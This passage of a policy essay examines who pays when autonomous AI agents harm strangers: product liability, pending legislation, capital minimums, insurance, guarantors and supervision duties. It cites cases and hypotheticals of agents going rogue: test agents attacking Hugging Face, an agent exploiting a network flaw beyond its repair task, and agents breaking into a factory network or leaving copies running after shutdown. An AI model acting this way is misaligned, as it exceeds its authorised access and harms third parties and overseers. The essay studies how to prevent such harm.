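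Delaware already requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee their company, but a stranger whom the company harms cannot enforce this duty. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The shareholder sued on the company's behalf because the directors owed the duty to the company. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. In a company with a sole owner, such as an AIC, a careless owner would have to sue themselves, so the duty would change the owner's behavior only if the agent's victims could enforce it.

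### Suing the developer

The developer may be able to pay when the owner can't. But few precedents establish who pays for what a rogue agent does or how careful a developer has to be, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, thinks Congress or the states need to change the law.

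American product liability law recognizes three kinds of defect, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) sets out:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked brake. This rarely fits an AI model, because every copy is the same.
- A design defect affects every copy. In many states the factory owner would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which means explaining how the developer should have trained or restricted the model.
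- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions. The factory owner would have to show that a better warning would have made the dealer restrict its agent.

Courts have started to accept that AI can be a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer. That ruling was preliminary, and the victim was a user of the chatbot, not a stranger. Product liability also fits badly when a developer has not supplied the model to anyone. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, lists internal deployment among the limits on product liability's scope. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own and were taking a test, so it would be hard to say that OpenAI had sold anybody a defective product.

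Legislators have responded with several measures, most of which are not law:

| Measure | Effect on victims | Status on December 5, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's AB 316 | Defendants cannot argue that the AI acted autonomously | In force since January 1 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Strict liability for defective software | Applies from December 9 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Would have made fault easier to prove | Withdrawn in 2025 |
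| AI LEAD Act | Federal product liability claims against developers | Introduced in the US Senate in 2025 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Liability for hacking by agents | Introduced in the US Senate |
| CLAIM Act | Easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |

Under AB 316, defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that they did not cause it, or that someone else was more at fault. The parts dealer's owner might also say that the law does not apply to them, because only the company used the AI.

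The EU directive is stronger. If the technical evidence is too difficult for a claimant, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. But only people can claim under it, not companies, and it does not cover property or data used exclusively for work. A family could use it if an agent deleted their photographs, for example. It applies only to products that reach the market after December 9, so claims about older products remain under the 1985 rules.

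The AI Liability Directive might have helped the factory. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make negligence claims involving AI easier, including those by businesses. In some cases courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses still have to rely on each country's own negligence law.

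In the United States, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing misaligned conduct directly. When the sponsors announced the outline, they emphasized civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft text, which followed on December 2, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The attack on the factory fits that description well, since the developer never intended its model to break into a stranger's network. But the draft has only one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. The bill focuses on frontier models, the most advanced ones, so it might not cover an agent running on an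 older model that its owner had downloaded.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act aims more narrowly to clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Any bill that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Others want frontier developers to be strictly liable. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where people have to pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a strict liability bill for state legislatures. According to its *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026), frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and those that release a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes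 for five years after the release. Deployers would be exempt from strict liability, but victims could still sue them for negligence.

A second bill from the institute would keep deployers more involved in liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026) treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else alters it substantially and unforeseeably. Courts could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with shares based on what each contributed to the harm. If the deployer is an LLC with no assets left, the victim could collect the deployer's share from the developer.

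Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could ask to be dismissed from a lawsuit if the developer is solvent and subject to the court's jurisdiction, unless the deployer is independently liable, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. This would probably get more victims paid. But it would give the owner of an AI-run company less reason to supervise, because a rich developer would pay for harm that the owner might have prevented.

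## Which rules would keep owners and developers supervising?

A rich developer can compensate the factory owner, but it does not choose the parts dealer's passwords or read the log of the dealer's agent. Whether a rule would improve oversight depends partly on whose expected loss it changes, and on whether that person controls the agent and can reduce the loss by supervising it.

For the parts dealer, monitoring costs $30,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of causing $10 million of harm from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. An owner who thinks only about money will pay for monitoring if it saves them at least $30,000 a year. The table shows how much it would save them under different rules, assuming the company is liable for the harm.

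| Rule | What monitoring saves the owner each year |
| --- | --- |
| Limited liability, $500,000 in the company | $7,500 |
| Limited liability, $2 million in the company | $30,000 |
| $10 million of insurance, same price for everyone | Nothing |
| $10 million of insurance, full discount for monitoring | $150,000 |
| Owner fully liable, with $300,000 outside the company | $12,000 |
| Owner fully liable, with $5 million outside the company | $82,500 |
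| Developer pays whatever the company cannot | $7,500 |

### Requiring more capital

A minimum capital rule could work in principle, because it gives the person who controls the agent more to lose. But a $2 million minimum is four times what the dealer has now, and it only just makes monitoring worthwhile. After a disaster, the factory owner would still be $8 million short.

A minimum capital requirement is also an expensive way to get monitoring. If the extra $1.5 million earns 4 percent a year in safe assets and could have earned 10 percent elsewhere, the owner loses $90,000 a year to get about $30,000 of monitoring. Covering the whole harm would take $10 million, which few small firms could raise. soniafpearson compares capital requirements to a tax that can push activity elsewhere. If American banks faced an 80 percent requirement, for example, much lending would move to less regulated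 firms. The owner of an AI-run company could similarly form it wherever the minimum is lowest.

Some proposals would attach the money for damages to the agent instead of a company. Leibo and colleagues discuss a "digital peculium", a fund of registered capital or insurance named after the Roman slave's fund. Its effect on oversight depends on whether it also caps the deployer's liability. If it doesn't, the factory owner gets $500,000 quickly and can still sue the deployer for the rest. If it does, the deployer has no more reason to supervise than the owner of an LLC with $500,000 in it. *From Slaves to Synths?* accepts that lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI if needed, but argues that any limit on liability should be transparent and follow the rules that already apply to other companies.

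### When does insurance make an owner more careful?

Insurance can cover a $10 million loss without anybody setting aside $10 million for each company, because most never make a large claim. But lawmakers would have to make it compulsory, because the dealer's owner would not buy it voluntarily. Without monitoring, the expected harm is $200,000 a year, so an insurer would have to charge at least that much, while the uninsured owner expects to lose only $10,000.

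Insurance by itself makes people less careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Whether it improves oversight depends on how the insurer sets the price. An insurer that can verify monitoring can charge a monitored owner $50,000 instead of $200,000 (plus the insurer's own costs in either case). Monitoring costs $30,000, so even a $30,000 discount would cover it. But an insurer that can't tell monitored agents from unmonitored ones has to charge everyone the same, so monitoring doesn't lower the owner's premium. A deductible, the part of each loss that the owner pays, would have to be $2 million to make monitoring worthwhile, and the owner has only $500,000.

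Insurance has an important advantage over capital when insurers can observe care. The alarm that would let the owner stop a break-in after an hour, reducing the harm from $10 million to $1 million, would save an owner with $2 million in the company $20,000 a year. It would save an insurer covering the whole loss $180,000 a year, and the insurer could offer most of that as a discount. Trout cites economic theory that supports this, suggesting that capital requirements may work better when an injurer mainly affects how likely an accident is, and insurance when the injurer mainly affects how bad it is.

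Insurance can also discourage people from running agents that aren't worth the risk, even if the insurer observes very little. An owner whose agent earns $20,000 a year would switch it off rather than pay a $200,000 premium.

The evidence that insurers reduce harm is mixed. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI agents, finds that they do it best when they specialize in one industry and cover rare disasters for a few large customers. Insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million than to small ones, and small businesses like the parts dealer mostly get standard cover with little individual scrutiny. Software might make it cheap to check the logs of thousands of small companies, much as American car insurers use devices that record how people drive. In one study Trout cites, drivers who accepted monitoring in exchange for a possible discount were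 safer to begin with, and then became 30 percent safer.

Insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid liability instead of preventing harm. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information about a breach from coming out. Strict liability makes this less useful, because hiding evidence of carelessness doesn't help a customer who has to pay regardless.

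Premiums depend heavily on a customer's past claims, but as soniafpearson points out, an agent that can shed its legal identity can leave that history behind. The insurer would therefore have to keep records on the owner and the model as well as the company, so that a dealer who restarts the same agent under a new name still pays premiums based on its past claims.

### What insurers cover in 2026

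Many ordinary business policies used to cover harm from AI because nobody had excluded it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. The broadest version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators to approve these exclusions. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that such exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most businesses haven't checked their policies.

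Cyber insurance may not help either. Most cyber policies assume that a loss begins with a security event such as unauthorized access. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) describes an agent that has permission to repair a company's network but exploits a flaw on its own initiative and exposes sensitive data. The company has a loss, but there may be no hacker, and the agent's initial access was authorized. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their policy wording because of agents.

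Specialist insurers are filling part of the gap. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that separate AI liability policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, so the parts dealer could probably find $10 million of cover. Trout says technology firms typically pay 0.3 to 3 percent of the limit for professional liability insurance. For the dealer, that would be $30,000 to $300,000, a range that includes the $200,000 an insurer would need to charge for the unmonitored agent.

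Several of these firms try to observe how much care their customers take. Armilla AI, which offers limits of up to $25 million, includes an independent evaluation of the AI system with each policy. Fortune (2025) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, has auditors try to make agents leak data or act dangerously, and bases its prices on how safe the system is. The startup Harbor, which raised $10 million (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026), wants to go further by monitoring every agent a customer runs, blocking bad actions before they happen and insuring the remaining risk. Harbor's approach is closest to the row of the table in which monitoring saves the owner $150,000.

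But these insurers have little to base their prices on. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that only deploy AI barely appear. Li, an actuary, adds that agents behave unpredictably and leave little audit trail. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports a claim by Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents. If that is roughly right, insurers can't just reuse their existing checklists.

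The dealer's owner would also need to read the policy closely. Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* describes a product that covers harm from an agent's actions "where no cyber event has occurred" and leaves breaches to a separate cyber policy. An agent that breaks into a factory's network has arguably caused a cyber event, so a compulsory insurance law would have to explicitly require cover for this kind of harm.

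Delaware's draft presumes that an AIC intended any foreseeable harm, which might give its insurer a reason not to pay, because liability policies usually exclude harm that the customer intended. Ordinary companies often also carry insurance for their directors and officers, which gives some claimants another source of money. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* calls the AIC an entirely new challenge for the insurers who sell that coverage.

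### Adding up companies and charging the developer

Requirements that apply to each company separately achieve little if the owner can split the business. Zucca would therefore add up liability across companies under common control, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog. If the parts dealer had split into 20 companies with $25,000 each, the factory owner could collect from all of them, and monitoring would again save the dealer's owner $7,500 a year instead of $375. But this only restores the incentive the dealer's owner had with one company, so lawmakers would still need to require more capital or insurance.

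Owners would try to avoid the rule by putting each company in the name of a different relative or nominee. A court could look at who set up the agents and receives the profits, but victims would have to find that person first, which is harder now that American companies no longer report their owners to FinCEN. The rule would also make borrowing more expensive, because a bank that lends to one company would have to consider what the other companies' agents might do. Lawmakers could reduce this cost by letting accident victims, but not ordinary creditors, collect from the whole group.

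Owners can't fix a defect in the model itself. Zucca would make developers liable for harm from such defects and require them to hold capital to pay for it. Developers control how they train and test the model, and if they host it, they can change it or cut off a customer.

The developer's share of the loss would have to be much larger than the 5 percent that banks keep when they bundle and sell loans. At 5 percent, the developer of the dealer's model would pay only $475,000 of the $9.5 million that the dealer could not pay. Zucca wants the developer to pay nearly all of the $9.5 million, or to pay for the full harm if nobody can observe its safety work.

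Taken literally, the stricter version would make the developer and the dealer together pay more than the harm, because the developer would owe $10 million and the dealer would still owe its $500,000. Both payments are useful, because each party could have prevented the disaster, but the factory owner shouldn't profit from it. The extra $500,000 could go to the state.

Courts would also have to separate defects from careless use. If the developer had to pay even when the dealer gave its agent reckless instructions, the owner's financial incentive to monitor would stay at $7,500. A developer that hosts the model could respond by charging careless customers more or refusing to serve them, which would make it a kind of supervisor. It might also refuse small businesses that are costly to check. A developer that releases a model's weights has no such control afterwards, so strict rules might lead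 smaller developers to stop releasing models or to release them from another country.

Some harm would be too large for even developers to pay for. A fault shared by 1,000 parts dealers could cause $10 billion of harm at once. Trout expects insurers to offer a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover and charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but not to offer limits well above $500 million.

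Trout would nevertheless require a few frontier developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes. To make this possible, governments would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. American nuclear operators formed a similar mutual after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It covers only companies that accept inspections by an industry institute, and the results affect premiums. However, the industry already had liability insurance before the accident, so having an insurer does not guarantee safety.

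Trout and Zucca disagree about whether developers should be able to meet the requirement with their own capital. Trout thinks this would waste most of the benefit, because an overconfident company racing its competitors would be judging its own risk. Trout's employer would gain from a rule requiring outside insurance, but the objection seems right, because capital makes a developer pay for its mistakes without helping it notice them. If regulators rely on capital, Zucca wants them to judge the rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. For example, a charge proportional to expected harm would reward every reduction in risk.

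### Guarantors and fully liable owners

Banks often ask the owners of small companies for personal guarantees, so limited liability may protect an owner from an accident victim but not from the bank. Lawmakers could require owners to give a similar guarantee to anyone the agent harms.

The guarantor needs both money and power over the agent. If the dealer's owner is the guarantor, monitoring becomes worthwhile only when they have $1.5 million of their own on top of the company's $500,000. A paid guarantor with no savings adds nothing. A rich guarantor who can't see the log or stop the agent can compensate victims but can't supervise. The promoter in Argentina's bill could end up in that position.

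A surety company could provide the guarantee instead. It would pay the victim and then try to recover the money from the owner, so it would have reason to check the owner's finances and controls beforehand. The main drawback of any guarantee is that it excludes people without much wealth, and one unlucky accident could ruin a careful guarantor. A cap of $1.5 million would limit the guarantor's loss and still give it reason to monitor the owner, though the factory owner would collect less.

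Abolishing limited liability for harm to strangers would make every owner liable for damages the company could not pay. This would affect rich owners most and have little effect on someone with $300,000. An owner that is itself a company with no assets would escape unless the rule reached the people behind it.

If a company has several owners, each could pay in proportion to their stake. Four equal investors in the parts dealer would owe $2.375 million each. Each would also get only a quarter of the benefit of supervising, so they would have to agree on who does it and share the cost. People unwilling to do that would not invest.

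### A duty to supervise and to be able to stop

Liability for harm has little effect on people who can't pay, and it applies only after the damage is done. A duty to supervise can work earlier, because an inspector can fine a company that has no working controls even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

The dealer's owner gains $22,500 a year by skipping the monitoring. If inspectors check one company in ten each year, a fine of more than $225,000 would make skipping it unprofitable on average. The company has $500,000, so it could pay a fine of that size, but it could not pay $10 million. The public would pay for the inspections, though software could do much of the checking.

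A duty to read logs would not be enough. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* observes that agents can change their approach much faster than humans can intervene. Against a four-minute break-in, the useful precautions are those that the owner sets up beforehand:

- limits on which systems the agent can reach,
- a block on dangerous commands, and
- an automatic stop when the agent does something unusual.

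The owner should also have to prove that the shutdown mechanism works. Under Delaware's draft, applicants only have to swear that they can terminate the agent. A regular drill, in which the owner shuts down the agent and checks that no copies or subordinate agents are still running, would be better evidence.

Any list like this will become outdated, and some owners will do only what is on it. Small firms would find the paperwork harder than large firms would. Lawmakers could apply the strictest duties only to agents that can move a lot of money or run commands on other people's systems. For example, an agent that can only draft emails for a human to send doesn't need a shutdown drill.

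### Should the law refuse wrappers altogether?

A simpler proposal is not to create companies for AI agents. Each agent would act in the name of an existing person or firm, which would answer for everything the agent did. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's warning about liability shields supports this position. So does an argument by Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, quoted by soniafpearson, that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a milder version from the scholar Baeyaert, who would give AI limited legal recognition in particular fields but keep ultimate liability with humans.

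The proposal works very well for rich deployers if they have to run agents in their own name rather than through a small subsidiary. It has no effect on deployers who have little to lose, so lawmakers would still have to require them to carry insurance or supervise their agents.

The proposal also has to deal with ordinary LLCs. If an "existing firm" can be an LLC that the deployer formed last week with $20,000, deployers can still limit their liability even if lawmakers refuse to create AICs and A-corps. Lawmakers would also have to make owners liable for harm that agents do through small companies, which is a much larger reform than rejecting Delaware's bill.

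Supporters of wrappers reply that people will use agents whether or not the agents are registered. In Fortune (2026), Delaware's backers add that corporations and public benefit corporations were also controversial at first. soniafpearson gives reasons to expect agents that no one can trace to a responsible person. Some people set agents free on purpose, and others may die or disappear while their agents keep running. An agent might also pay a human to open an account for it.

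This is a good argument for some kind of registration, but registration doesn't require limited liability. Rajagopalan would treat an unregistered agent like a ship without a flag, presumed unlawful, so that any compliant provider may refuse to serve it. This rule would work just as well if each agent were registered to a person. Either way, it would miss agents running on private hardware or with stolen credentials.

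An agent whose owner has died is a harder case because it may have no one left to act for. The law could require the owner's estate to take over the agent or shut it down, and a court could order the hosting company to switch it off if the estate did neither. Courts could also seize the agent's money, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, and none of these measures requires a company with limited liability.

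The strongest argument for the wrapper is that some deployers would hide an agent if they were fully liable but would register it in exchange for a cap on liability. Nobody knows how many such deployers there are. Delaware's test could provide some evidence if the state also let applicants register agents without the liability shield and offered them something else, such as a lower fee.
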